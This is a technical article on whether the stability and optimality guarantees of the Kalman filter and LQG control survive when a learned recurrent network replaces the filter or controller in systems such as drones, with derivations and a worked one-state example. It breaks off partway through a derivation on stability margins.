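# Replacing the Kalman filter with a learned recurrent controller in safety-critical control: which stability and optimality guarantees survive

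## The control loop, the Kalman filter and the learned replacement

The Kalman filter is an algorithm that estimates the condition of a machine, including quantities no sensor measures directly, from a stream of noisy sensor readings. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, the Apollo programme used a version of it for navigation, and it now runs in aircraft, ships, spacecraft and the open-source autopilots that fly small drones. In a control system, the filter usually feeds a second algorithm, the controller, which turns the estimate into commands for motors or valves. For linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and a quadratic measure of cost, mathematicians have proved that no other algorithm does better on average than the right filter combined with the right controller.

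A recurrent neural network is a trained function that carries memory from one time step to the next. It can replace the filter, or both the filter and the controller, and researchers have already flown recurrent networks on real quadrotors. But the stability and optimality proofs are for the original algorithm. Whether any of them still apply depends on what the network replaces and how its designers constrained it.

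### A drone holding its height

Control engineers call the physical system under control, including its actuators and sensors, the *plant*. For a drone hovering ten metres above a field, the plant is the airframe, motors, propellers and instruments. The plant's *state* is the set of variables that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine how it will evolve. For vertical motion, the state is mostly height and vertical velocity, but it also includes propeller speed because motors take time to respond. A working autopilot tracks more variables. The filter in PX4, an open-source autopilot, estimates position, velocity, orientation, wind, terrain height, the local magnetic field and the slowly drifting offsets of its sensors.

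Each type of height sensor has different sources of error. A barometer infers height from air pressure, so its reading at a constant altitude drifts with the weather and the sensor's temperature. PX4 estimates that drift using satellite height as a reference. A downward range finder measures the distance to whatever lies below, which is a poor guide to height over uneven or cluttered ground. Accelerometer readings must be integrated twice to give height, and small errors accumulate in the process. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, the guide to another open-source autopilot, the result is usable for only a few seconds. Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues combine all three types of sensor in one filter for indoor flight, because each has limitations on its own.

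The controller compares the height with the target and adjusts the thrust, the thrust moves the drone, and the sensors measure the movement. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, defines feedback as this kind of mutual influence between connected dynamical systems. Feedback makes the drone robust to change, so it can hold its height as the battery weakens, or with a heavier camera on board, without anyone giving the controller the new values. But badly designed feedback can make a plant unstable, and any feedback carries sensor noise into the plant's motion.

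### Why the controller needs memory

Suppose the barometer reads ten metres. The drone may be stationary or descending through that height, and the controller can't tell which from one reading, though the two cases need different thrust. If each reading has a random error of 0.3 metres and readings come every 0.05 seconds, a velocity calculated from two consecutive readings has a typical error of about 8.5 metres per second, which is too large to be useful for hovering. The controller therefore has to combine many readings, so it needs to store them or a summary of them.

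Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) write in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a controller acting only on the latest reading is generally suboptimal when that reading does not determine the state. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) write in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* that in many cases even stabilising such a plant requires memory.

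The classical remedy, described in the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010), is to simulate the plant in software and feed the simulated state to the controller. Driving the simulation with the same commands as the real plant is not enough, because the exact starting state is unknown and the initial error follows the plant's own dynamics, fading at the plant's pace if the plant is stable and growing if it is not. The engineer therefore also uses the difference between the predicted and actual readings to correct the simulated state. In the notes' two-variable example, the slowest part of the error fades at a rate of 0.18 per unit of time without this correction. The correction lets the designer choose the rates, which are set to 3 and 4 in the example.

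A good estimate does not stabilise a system by itself. If the drone is falling, even a perfect estimator only tracks the fall. FBSwiki's *Output Feedback* explains that, for a linear plant, an estimator and a feedback law acting on its estimate can together form a stabilising controller, provided that the commands can steer every state variable and every state variable can be determined from the readings.

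### Predict, compare, correct

The Kalman filter is one way to decide how far each prediction error should correct the state estimate. It stores the current estimate and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each variable is and how the errors in different variables are correlated. Between readings, the filter moves the estimate forward with a model of the plant and increases the uncertainty to allow for disturbances. When a reading arrives, it subtracts the reading it had predicted to get the *innovation*. It multiplies the innovation by the *Kalman gain*, the matrix that sets how far each innovation corrects the estimate, and adds the result to the estimate. It then reduces the uncertainty and starts again.

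The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the sensor, the higher the gain. Because the covariance matrix links the variables, a satellite position reading can also correct the estimates of velocity, tilt and gyroscope offset.

ArduPilot's guide to an early version of its filter, since replaced, describes what a wrong gain does to an aircraft. If the operator enters too small a value for barometer noise, the filter follows every fluctuation in the reading and the copter jiggles up and down. If the value is too large, the copter's height wanders. Later versions of the filter have the same trade-off.

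The plain Kalman filter assumes a linear plant. Drones are nonlinear, so autopilots run an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the nonlinear equations at every step with a linear approximation around the current estimate. Optimal linear state feedback multiplies the estimated state by a matrix to get the command. Combining it with the plain filter gives the *LQG controller* (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), which is optimal for a linear plant with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

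### The same recursion, trained

Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, write a recurrent network as a pair of functions:

$$s_t = G_\theta(y_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = F_\theta(y_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the new measurement, $s_{t-1}$ the old memory, $s_t$ the new memory, $\hat{x}_t$ the output, and $\theta$ the weights that training adjusts. Like the Kalman filter, the network takes in a measurement and the old memory and returns a new memory and an output. In the filter, every number in the memory has a physical meaning, and the update rule follows from the plant model and the noise statistics. The network's update rule depends on weights that training selects to reduce an error or a cost over many example runs, and its memory comes to hold whatever information helps reduce that error or cost.

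If the network outputs commands to the actuators, it is a *recurrent controller*, meaning a controller with an internal memory that turns a stream of measurements into control actions. The LQG controller already has this form, and Leeftink and colleagues write it as a linear recursion whose memory is a transformed copy of the Kalman estimate. Gu and colleagues train recurrent controllers that consist of a linear recursion plus a set of nonlinear units. With enough memory and the weights on the nonlinear units set to zero, such a controller can reproduce an LQG controller exactly. The set that training searches therefore contains the optimum for the linear case, but the form of the network does not ensure that training will find it.

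Leeftink and colleagues argue that a recurrent controller's memory needs to contain only the sensitivity of the remaining cost to each state variable, since the best action depends on that. This is less than a belief about the hidden state (a probability for each possible value), which the memory is usually thought to approximate. It also makes the controller harder to assess, because it may fly well without holding any number that an assessor could check against the true height.

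### Three replacements under one name

People use the phrase "replacing the Kalman filter with a neural network" for three quite different changes.

The mildest replacement is a learned gain. The plant model still makes the prediction, and the correction is still a gain times the innovation, but a network computes the gain from recent innovations and recent changes in the estimate. The engineer then needs no noise statistics, and the other signals in the filter keep their meaning.

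A learned estimator also removes the need for a model of the plant. A network turns readings into a state estimate, and the existing controller acts on that estimate as before. Shlezinger and colleagues point out that such networks lack the filter's theoretical guarantees and do not readily provide a measure of the uncertainty in their estimates. They are also harder to adapt to a known change in the plant. An engineer could update the filter by entering a new matrix, but the network may need lengthy retraining.

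A network can also map measurements directly to actions, replacing both the filter and the feedback law. This removes the interface between estimation and control, so the two cannot be tested separately.

A policy described as end-to-end may still rely on a separate state estimator, so the label doesn't show which part of the control loop was replaced. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters and flew it on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. They call the policy end-to-end, which is accurate at the output, where the network commands the four motors individually. But its inputs are position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and the previous action, and on the real aircraft those state estimates come from a conventional estimator, often an extended Kalman filter. The network therefore replaced the controller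 and kept the filter. It uses its memory to identify what kind of aircraft it is flying. From the memory alone, a linear formula recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio of simulated quadrotors with an $R^2$ of 0.949.

The estimator still mattered. Eschmann and colleagues saw slow vertical oscillations among quadrotors that had no extended Kalman filter and took their velocity directly from a motion-capture system. They suspect communication delay, and reproduced the effect in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They list removing the state estimator and feeding raw motion-sensor data to the network as future work.

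### Reasons to replace it

The case for a learned replacement starts with the situations where the Kalman filter's assumptions fail. Plant models are approximations, and some are crude. Shlezinger and colleagues cite a vehicle model that assumes constant velocity, and the relation between a vehicle's speed and its motor currents, which is hard to write down at all. The filter's noise terms have to represent both real randomness and the model's own errors, so their true distribution is usually unknown and often not Gaussian. On a nonlinear plant, the extended Kalman filter is suboptimal even when the model is accurate, by a margin that depends largely on how nonlinear the plant is.

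The LQG controller minimises a quadratic cost, but the real objective may not be quadratic. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the reward drops to zero permanently once the state leaves its permitted range, which no quadratic function can express. Classical controllers also take work to tune. Changing a drone's propellers or battery type often means retuning them, and Eschmann and colleagues aim to eliminate that work.

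These same facts weaken the existing loop's guarantees. Its proofs hold for the model, and engineers call any difference between the real plant and the model used for design or verification *model mismatch*. Shlezinger and colleagues warn that the filter's performance and reliability degrade considerably under such mismatch. A fair comparison therefore measures the learned loop against the existing loop's performance on the real plant, which may be well below what the textbook theorem guarantees.

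### The guarantees at stake

A control loop can have some of the following properties without having others. *Optimal estimation* means that no other estimator using the same readings has a smaller mean squared error. *Optimal control cost* means that no other controller using the same readings has a lower average cost. The cost is usually the squared deviation from the target plus the squared control effort. On a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, a controller's *excess cost* is its average cost minus that of the optimal LQG controller on the same plant.

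*Stability* has two common meanings. In FBSwiki, it means that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Gu and colleagues require the undisturbed plant to converge to its operating point from any initial state, and for uses such as aircraft control they do not accept a single diverging trajectory. A nonlinear loop may converge only from some initial states, which make up its *region of attraction*. The *stability margin* is how much the plant can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable.

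*Staying inside safe limits* means that the state never leaves a permitted set, for example that the drone never sinks below two metres. Stability does not imply this, because a stable loop can overshoot, and neither does optimal average cost. If the disturbances are Gaussian, no controller can guarantee it, because a gust of any size has some probability. A proof therefore has to assume bounded disturbances or allow a small chance of failure.

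Last, an *honest error estimate* is one whose stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. If the filter reports a standard deviation of half a metre and the errors are Gaussian, the true height should lie within one metre of the estimate about 95% of the time. Other software depends on this figure. ArduPilot's filter rejects readings whose innovation exceeds a set number of standard deviations, so a filter that understates its uncertainty will discard good data.

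### A plant with one state

One state variable is enough to put numbers on most of these properties. The example plant is

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t) + v(t)$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target, $u$ the command, $w$ the disturbance, $y$ the reading and $v$ the sensor noise. The two noises are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and the cost is the long-run average of $x^2 + u^2$.

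Without control, a deviation grows by 20% per step and doubles in about four steps. The error of an uncorrected simulation would grow just as fast. A controller with no memory can stabilise this plant. Setting $u = -k\,y$ multiplies the deviation by $1.2 - k$ at each step, so any $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2 works. Memory can reduce the cost, however. The sensor noise has the same variance as the disturbance, and a controller that acts on raw readings feeds all of that noise, scaled by $k$, back into the plant.

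## What the Kalman filter guarantees, and on what assumptions

The Kalman filter's guarantees are theorems about a mathematical model of the plant, which consists of two equations:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the command and $y_t$ the reading. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own, $B$ how commands change it, and $C$ which combinations of state variables the sensors measure. The disturbance $w_t$ and the sensor noise $v_t$ have mean zero and covariance matrices $\Sigma_w$ and $\Sigma_v$.

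The full set of theorems assumes that the process noise, the measurement noise and the initial state are Gaussian and independent of one another. Both noises are also *white*, meaning that their values at different steps are independent. The theorems further assume that every combination of readings carries some noise, so $\Sigma_v$ is positive definite, and that the designer knows all five matrices exactly, along with the mean and covariance of the initial state.

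### The filter's equations

Let $\hat x_t$ be the estimate of $x_t$ from the readings up to $y_{t-1}$, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance of its error. When the reading $y_t$ arrives, the filter computes

$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + B u_t + L_t\,(y_t - C\hat x_t)$$

$$L_t = A\Sigma_t C^\top \left(C\Sigma_t C^\top + \Sigma_v\right)^{-1}$$

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\Sigma_t A^\top + \Sigma_w - L_t\left(C\Sigma_t C^\top + \Sigma_v\right)L_t^\top$$

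The difference $y_t - C\hat x_t$ is the innovation, and $L_t$ is the Kalman gain, multiplied here by $A$ so that the correction applies to the next step's estimate. The last line is the Riccati equation, and its final term is the uncertainty that the measurement removes.

The equations for $L_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ don't include the readings, so an engineer can compute every gain before the filter runs, as *Optimal Filtering* (Anderson and Moore, 1979) points out. The drawback is that the stated uncertainty $\Sigma_t$ is the same whether the filter's predictions are good or wildly wrong, so it is accurate only if the matrices are right.

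### Why no other estimator has a smaller error

Write $Y$ for all the readings so far, and let $f(Y)$ be any estimate of the state computed from them. Its mean squared error, given the readings, splits into two parts:

$$E\big[\|x - f(Y)\|^2 \,\big|\, Y\big] = \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(x \mid Y) + \big\|E[x \mid Y] - f(Y)\big\|^2$$

The choice of $f$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $f(Y)$ is the conditional mean $E[x \mid Y]$. This holds for any distribution and any function $f$, including a neural network. The remaining step is to show that the Kalman filter computes the conditional mean.

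That follows from a standard property of Gaussian variables. If $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, then $x$ given $y$ is also Gaussian, with mean $\bar x + \Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}(y - \bar y)$ and covariance $\Sigma_{xx} - \Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yy}^{-1}\Sigma_{yx}$. Anderson and Moore apply this rule once per reading. Suppose that, given the readings up to $y_{t-1}$, the state $x_t$ is Gaussian with mean $\hat x_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. Given those same readings, $y_t$ is then Gaussian with mean $C\hat x_t$ and covariance $C\Sigma_t C^\top + \Sigma_v$, and its covariance with $x_t$ is $\Sigma_t C^\top$. The rule gives the corrected mean

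$$\hat x_t + \Sigma_t C^\top\left(C\Sigma_t C^\top + \Sigma_v\right)^{-1}(y_t - C\hat x_t)$$

Multiplying by $A$ and adding $Bu_t$, which is known by then, gives the filter's equation for $\hat x_{t+1}$. The covariance equation follows in the same way. Because the initial state is Gaussian, the argument applies at the first step and repeats at every later one.

The filter gives the whole conditional distribution of the state as well as its mean. Kalman and Bucy added in their 1961 paper on the continuous-time version, *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, that with Gaussian noise the same estimate is also best for many other error measures. On a plant that meets the assumptions, a recurrent estimator of any size, trained on any amount of data, can at best match the Kalman filter.

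### When the noise is not Gaussian

Much of this still holds without the Gaussian assumption, as long as the noise has a known mean and covariance and is uncorrelated from step to step. Anderson and Moore prove that, of all the gains a filter of the form above could use, the Kalman gains give the smallest error variance for every state variable and every linear combination of state variables.

Kalman and Bucy use a geometric argument to reach the same conclusion for linear functions of the past readings. They treat random variables as vectors, with covariance as the inner product. The linear functions of the readings then form a subspace, and the best linear estimate is the orthogonal projection of the true state onto it. The error of this estimate is uncorrelated with every reading, so by the Pythagorean theorem any other linear estimate has a larger mean squared error. The argument uses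 only covariances, so it holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

But a nonlinear estimator may do better. Suppose a quantity equals $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a sensor adds an error of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, also with equal probability. The best linear estimate is 0.8 times the reading, and its mean squared error is 0.2. But the reading always has the same sign as the quantity, so an estimator that outputs the sign of the reading makes no error. Real noise rarely allows error-free estimates, but a learned estimator can in principle beat the Kalman filter even on a linear plant with an exact model, if the noise is far enough from Gaussian.

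### Why the error settles

An optimal filter need not be stable, as Kalman and Bucy warned. The smallest achievable error could still grow without limit, or the filter could stop correcting its own mistakes. Subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's gives the dynamics of the estimation error $e_t = x_t - \hat x_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = (A - L_t C)\,e_t + w_t - L_t v_t$$

The command cancels out of the equation for the estimation error. With a constant gain $L$, an initial error dies out if every eigenvalue of $A - LC$ has absolute value below one. Engineers call such a matrix stable.

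The conditions for this concern the plant's *modes*, patterns of motion that the plant multiplies by a fixed number at each step. A mode is stable if that number's absolute value is below one, marginal if it equals one and unstable if it exceeds one. The plant must be *detectable*, meaning that every unstable or marginal mode shows up in the readings. The disturbance must also excite every such mode, which textbooks call stabilisability of $A$ with the square root of $\Sigma_w$. If both conditions hold and the matrices are constant, $\Sigma_t$ converges to the same limit $\Sigma$ from any initial covariance, and the resulting $A - LC$ is stable. Kalman and Bucy originally made the stronger assumption that every mode, including the stable ones, shows up in the readings and is excited by the disturbance.

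Shimkin's lecture notes *The Steady-State Filter* (2009) give a compact proof, which begins by showing that $\Sigma_t$ stays bounded. Detectability ensures that some constant gain $L_1$ makes $A - L_1 C$ stable. A filter with that gain has a bounded error covariance, and the Kalman filter does at least as well at every step.

The proof then shows that a larger initial uncertainty never leads to a smaller one later. The Riccati equation has an equivalent form as a minimisation over the gain:

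$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \min_L \left[(A - LC)\Sigma_t(A - LC)^\top + L\Sigma_v L^\top + \Sigma_w\right]$$

For every fixed $L$ the bracket increases with $\Sigma_t$, so its minimum does too. Now start from a perfectly known state, with $\Sigma_0 = 0$. The next covariance $\Sigma_1$ can't be smaller than zero, so $\Sigma_2$ can't be smaller than $\Sigma_1$, and so on. A sequence that increases and stays bounded must converge, and its limit $\Sigma$ solves the steady-state equation

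$$\Sigma = (A - LC)\Sigma(A - LC)^\top + L\Sigma_v L^\top + \Sigma_w$$

Stability follows by contradiction. Suppose $A - LC$ had an eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $|\lambda| \ge 1$, and let the row vector $q$ be its left eigenvector. Multiplying the steady-state equation by $q$ on the left and by its conjugate transpose $q^*$ on the right gives

$$(1 - |\lambda|^2)\,q\Sigma q^* = q L\Sigma_v L^\top q^* + q\Sigma_w q^*$$

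The left side is zero or negative and the right side is zero or positive, so both are zero. Since $\Sigma_v$ is positive definite, $qL = 0$, and therefore $qA = \lambda q$. The last term gives $q\Sigma_w = 0$. The plant would then have an unstable or marginal mode that the disturbance doesn't excite, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

The Kalman filter's error covariance also converges to $\Sigma$ from any other initial covariance, because it lies between two sequences that converge to $\Sigma$. The upper one is the error covariance of a filter that starts from the same initial covariance and always uses the constant gain $L$. It converges to $\Sigma$ because $A - LC$ is stable. The lower one is the sequence that began at zero.

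Many applications use the constant gain $L$ throughout. This loses no accuracy in the long run because the optimal gain converges to $L$, but early estimates can be much worse, and Anderson and Moore warn of serious losses in some applications. In steady state, engineers can also check the model in operation. Shimkin shows that if the matrices are right, the innovations are white with covariance $C\Sigma C^\top + \Sigma_v$. Logged innovations that are too large, or that correlate from one step to the next, indicate an error in the model.

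### What fails without each condition

Without detectability, the estimation error grows, and so does the covariance the filter computes for it. Suppose the example plant's sensor fails and $C$ becomes zero. The Riccati equation reduces to $\Sigma_{t+1} = 1.44\,\Sigma_t + 1$, and the error's standard deviation reaches about 58 after 20 steps, even if the initial state is known exactly. On a larger plant, the same happens to any unstable mode that the disturbance excites and the readings miss, even if the filter tracks the other modes well. The remedy is another sensor. A learned estimator can't help, because the readings don't contain the information.

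Missing excitation is more dangerous, because the filter's computed error is small while the true error may be growing. With the sensor restored and the disturbance removed from the model, the covariance follows $\Sigma_{t+1} = 1.44\,\Sigma_t/(\Sigma_t + 1)$. If the engineer declares the initial state exactly known, $\Sigma_t$ and the gain stay at zero, so no reading ever changes the estimate. An initial error of one millimetre then grows by 20% per step and passes one metre after 38 steps, while the computed error is still zero. With any positive initial uncertainty, the covariance instead converges to 0.44, and the error is then multiplied by 0.83 at each step.

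For a marginal mode, a positive initial uncertainty is not enough to make the filter stable. Kalman and Bucy consider a particle that leaves the origin at a constant but unknown velocity while a noisy sensor measures its position. Nothing disturbs the particle, so the computed error variance and the gain both tend to zero. The filter gives new measurements less and less weight, and Kalman and Bucy calculate that it is not stable. A drone's filter would have the same fault if it modelled the wind as an unknown constant. After a long hover, the gain on the wind estimate would be close to zero, so the estimate would hardly respond to a change in the wind.

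Engineers can avoid the fault by entering a small disturbance for every such variable, even if they don't believe the disturbance exists. This works because the $\Sigma_w$ in the proof is whatever they enter. If $A$ and $C$ are right and the entered covariances satisfy the conditions, $A - LC$ is stable even when those covariances are wrong. In that case the filter is no longer optimal and its error estimate is no longer accurate, but its error still settles.

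### Joining the filter to the feedback law

The LQG controller sends the command $u_t = -K\hat x_t$, where $K$ is the gain that would be optimal if the sensors measured the whole state exactly. For a cost equal to the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$,

$$K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1}B^\top P A$$

$$P = A^\top P\,(A - BK) + Q$$

The filter's steady-state Riccati equation becomes the equation for $P$ when $A$ is replaced with $A^\top$, $C$ with $B^\top$, $\Sigma_w$ with $Q$ and $\Sigma_v$ with $R$. Kálmán proved this duality in the 1960 paper by comparing the solutions of the two problems. The filter's convergence proof therefore applies to the control problem too. The matrix $A - BK$ is stable if the commands can influence every unstable or marginal mode and every such mode affects the cost. The optimal controller may leave a mode unstable if that mode doesn't affect the cost.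 Such a mode is the counterpart of one that the disturbance doesn't excite in the filtering problem.

Stability of the complete loop takes one more step. Substituting $\hat x_t = x_t - e_t$ into the plant's equation gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ e_{t+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} A - BK & BK \\ 0 & A - LC \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_t \\ e_t \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} w_t \\ w_t - L v_t \end{bmatrix}$$

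The matrix is block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of $A - BK$ together with those of $A - LC$. The loop is stable exactly when both blocks are. An engineer can therefore design the feedback gain as if the state were known, and the filter as if the plant were uncontrolled. This is called the *separation principle*.

The stability argument depends on the zero in the lower left corner, which means that the state does not affect the estimation error. The zero is there because the filter contains an exact copy of the plant and receives the command that the actuators actually carry out. If the real plant's matrix is $A + \Delta$, then $\Delta$ replaces the zero. The state and the error then affect each other, and the eigenvalues of the separate blocks no longer determine whether the closed loop is stable. The loop can become unstable even though the LQG controller is optimal for the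 model, because LQG has no guaranteed stability margin.

### The price of partial observation

Separation also holds for the cost. AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*, where LQG controllers serve as the teachers for a neural network, give a short derivation. The equation for $P$ implies that, for every state and command,

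$$x^\top Q x + u^\top R u + (Ax + Bu)^\top P(Ax + Bu) - x^\top P x = (u + Kx)^\top S\,(u + Kx)$$

with $S = R + B^\top P B$. Average this over a long run. The disturbance adds $\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_w)$ to the cost at each step, and the remaining terms in $P$ cancel between successive steps, provided that the mean square of the state stays bounded. Any such controller therefore has the average cost

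$$J = \operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_w) + \text{the long-run average of } E\big[(u_t + Kx_t)^\top S\,(u_t + Kx_t)\big]$$

If the sensors measured the state exactly, the command $u_t = -Kx_t$ would make the last term zero. The cost under full state feedback is therefore $\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_w)$.

With noisy readings, write $u_t + Kx_t$ as $(u_t + K\hat x_t) + Ke_t$. The controller can choose only the part in brackets. Given the readings, $e_t$ has mean zero, so the cross terms average out. Its covariance is $\Sigma$ whatever the controller does, because the command enters the plant and the filter through the same term $Bu_t$. The best choice is to set the bracket to zero with $u_t = -K\hat x_t$ (for any other controller, what remains there is exactly the excess cost). The optimal cost is

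$$J^* = \operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_w) + \operatorname{tr}(S K \Sigma K^\top)$$

AL-Sunni and colleagues call the last term the price of partial observation. The derivation does not assume a linear controller, so no network with access to the same readings can have a lower average cost on a plant that meets the assumptions. The derivation also shows that a controller gains nothing by moving the plant to learn more about its state. This is not true in general for nonlinear plants, where a command can change how much the sensors reveal.

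If only the Gaussian assumption fails, the same feedback gain $K$ remains optimal, but it should act on the true conditional mean of the state, which may be a nonlinear function of the readings. So with a linear plant and a quadratic cost, non-Gaussian noise is a reason to replace the filter and keep the feedback law.

### The example plant, solved

In the example plant, $A = 1.2$ and every other matrix equals one. The steady-state Riccati equation is

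$$\Sigma = \frac{1.44\,\Sigma}{\Sigma + 1} + 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Sigma^2 - 1.44\,\Sigma - 1 = 0$$

Its solutions are 1.952 and $-0.512$, and only the positive one can be a variance. The Kalman gain is $L = 1.2 \times 1.952/2.952 = 0.794$. Each step therefore multiplies an initial error by $1.2 - 0.794 = 0.406$, the *error pole*, shrinking it by about 59%.

The error variance converges quickly. If the initial state is known exactly, it rises from 0 to 1, 1.72, 1.91 and 1.95 in successive steps. If the initial variance is 100, it falls to 2.43 after one reading and 2.02 after two. With the same initial variance but the constant gain of 0.794 from the start, it would still be about 18 after one reading.

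Because the cost weights equal the noise variances, the control problem has the same Riccati equation. So $P$ is also 1.952, $K$ is also 0.794, and both eigenvalues of the closed loop are 0.406. The optimal cost is

$$J^* = 1.952 + 2.952 \times 0.794^2 \times 1.952 = 1.952 + 3.63 = 5.58$$

The price of partial observation is 3.63, or about 65% of the total.

The controller itself is very small. Substituting the command into the filter gives $\hat x_{t+1} = -0.387\,\hat x_t + 0.794\,y_t$, so its entire memory is one number. Written out in terms of past readings, the command is

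$$u_t = -0.630\,y_{t-1} + 0.244\,y_{t-2} - 0.094\,y_{t-3} + \dots$$

and each weight is about 39% of the one before, with the opposite sign.

The optimal cost of 5.58 applies to controllers that compute the command before they process the current reading. If the computer is fast enough to use $y_t$ in $u_t$, the error variance at the moment of action falls from 1.952 to 0.661 and the optimal cost falls to 3.18. The memoryless law $u = -k\,y$ also uses the current reading, and its lowest cost is about 3.24, at $k = 0.57$. This is below 5.58 only because the law has a newer reading, so the right benchmark for it is 3.18. If the memoryless law has to use the previous reading, its lowest cost is about 5.95. Memory therefore lowers the cost by about 2% when the current reading is available and 6% when it is not, much less than the newer reading does. A comparison between a network and an LQG controller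 is valid only if both receive the same readings at the same time.

The plant also shows that the filter can remain stable even when its estimates are no longer optimal and its reported error variance is wrong. Suppose the engineer enters a disturbance variance of 0.01 when the true value is 1. The resulting gain is 0.384 and the error pole is 0.816, so the filter is still stable. But its actual error variance is 3.43, compared with 1.95 had the engineer entered the correct value, and the filter reports 0.47. The reported variance implies typical errors of 0.7, when they are about 1.9.

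The table lists the assumptions behind each guarantee. Every guarantee requires a linear plant and a filter that uses the true $A$, $B$ and $C$ and receives the actual commands.

| Guarantee | Further assumptions | Example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest mean squared error of any estimator | White Gaussian noise, Gaussian initial state, correct covariances | Error variance 1.95 |
| Smallest mean squared error of any linear estimator | Uncorrelated noise with mean zero, correct covariances | Error variance 1.95 |
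| Honest error covariance | Uncorrelated noise with mean zero, correct covariances; Gaussian noise as well for 95% ranges | Innovation variance 2.95 |
| Convergent covariance and stable estimation error | Constant matrices, detectability, an entered disturbance that excites every unstable or marginal mode, no perfect sensor | Error pole 0.406 |
| Stable closed loop | Stable $A - LC$ and stable $A - BK$ | Both eigenvalues 0.406 |
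| Lowest average cost of any controller | Quadratic cost, white Gaussian noise, correct covariances, stable closed loop, same readings for every controller compared | Cost 5.58 |
| Lowest average cost of any linear controller | Quadratic cost, uncorrelated noise with mean zero, correct covariances, stable closed loop, same readings for every controller compared | Cost 5.58 |

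## Checking what the existing loop guarantees on the real plant

Every guarantee in that table requires the true $A$, $B$ and $C$, which no engineer knows exactly. Before replacing a loop, an engineer therefore needs to know what the existing loop achieves on the real plant.

Suppose the example plant's actuator has weakened, so that a command $u$ moves the state by only $0.6\,u$, but the LQG controller was designed for the full effect. The loop remains stable, but its average cost is 12.1 instead of 5.58. If the engineer measures the new input gain and recomputes the controller, the cost falls to 7.74, which is the optimum for the weakened plant. A network trained on this plant might reach a cost of 9, which is much better than the existing loop but worse than the recomputed controller. The original cost of 5.58 is not a useful benchmark here, because no controller can reach it on the weakened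 plant.

Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, report that they nearly drew the wrong conclusion from such a comparison. Their Kalman filter with a recurrent network inside it tracked radar targets clearly more accurately than a standard linear filter with noise covariances estimated from data. They then tuned the standard filter's covariances by gradient descent, using the same data and error measure as for the network. The standard filter beat the network on both of their benchmarks, so the network's earlier advantage came entirely from how it was trained. They list ten published studies with the same flaw. According to *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021), some comparisons ignore the baseline filter's tuning, and others tune it using noise estimates or heuristics.

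The stability theorem still holds for the tuned filter if $A$ and $C$ are right, because the tuning method only allows positive definite covariances. But the uncertainty the filter reports may no longer match its actual error. Multiplying every covariance by the same factor leaves the gains unchanged, so training for accuracy alone can't determine the scale of the reported uncertainty, and the engineer has to set it afterwards.

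### How wrong the model may be

In the 1970s, control engineers learned that an optimal loop can be fragile. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a classified design study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. In both cases, the designers had paid too little attention to stability margins.

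For the example plant, the margin takes a few lines to compute. Let $m$ be the true input gain, which the controller assumes to be 1. The plant and controller together follow

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ \hat x_{t+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.2 & -0.794\,m \\ 0.794 & -0.387 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_t \\ \hat x_t \end{bmatrix} + \text{noise}$$

The trace of this matrix is 0.813 and its determinant is $0.630\,m - 0.464$. Both eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle when the determinant is between $0.813 - 1$ and 1, which requires $m$ to be between about 0.44 and 2.33. The actuator can lose more than half its effect, or more than double it, before the loop becomes unstable. The loop also tolerates one extra step of delay between controller and actuator, but not two.

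Nothing in LQG theory ensures margins this wide. John Doyle proved this in 1978 with a plant that has only two states. In continuous time, it is

$$\dot x = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}x + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}m\,u + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

The cost is the average of $q\,(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. The disturbance has intensity $s$, the sensor noise has intensity 1, and the controller again assumes $m = 1$. The optimal feedback law is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, and the Kalman gain is $d$ for both states, with

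$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + s}$$

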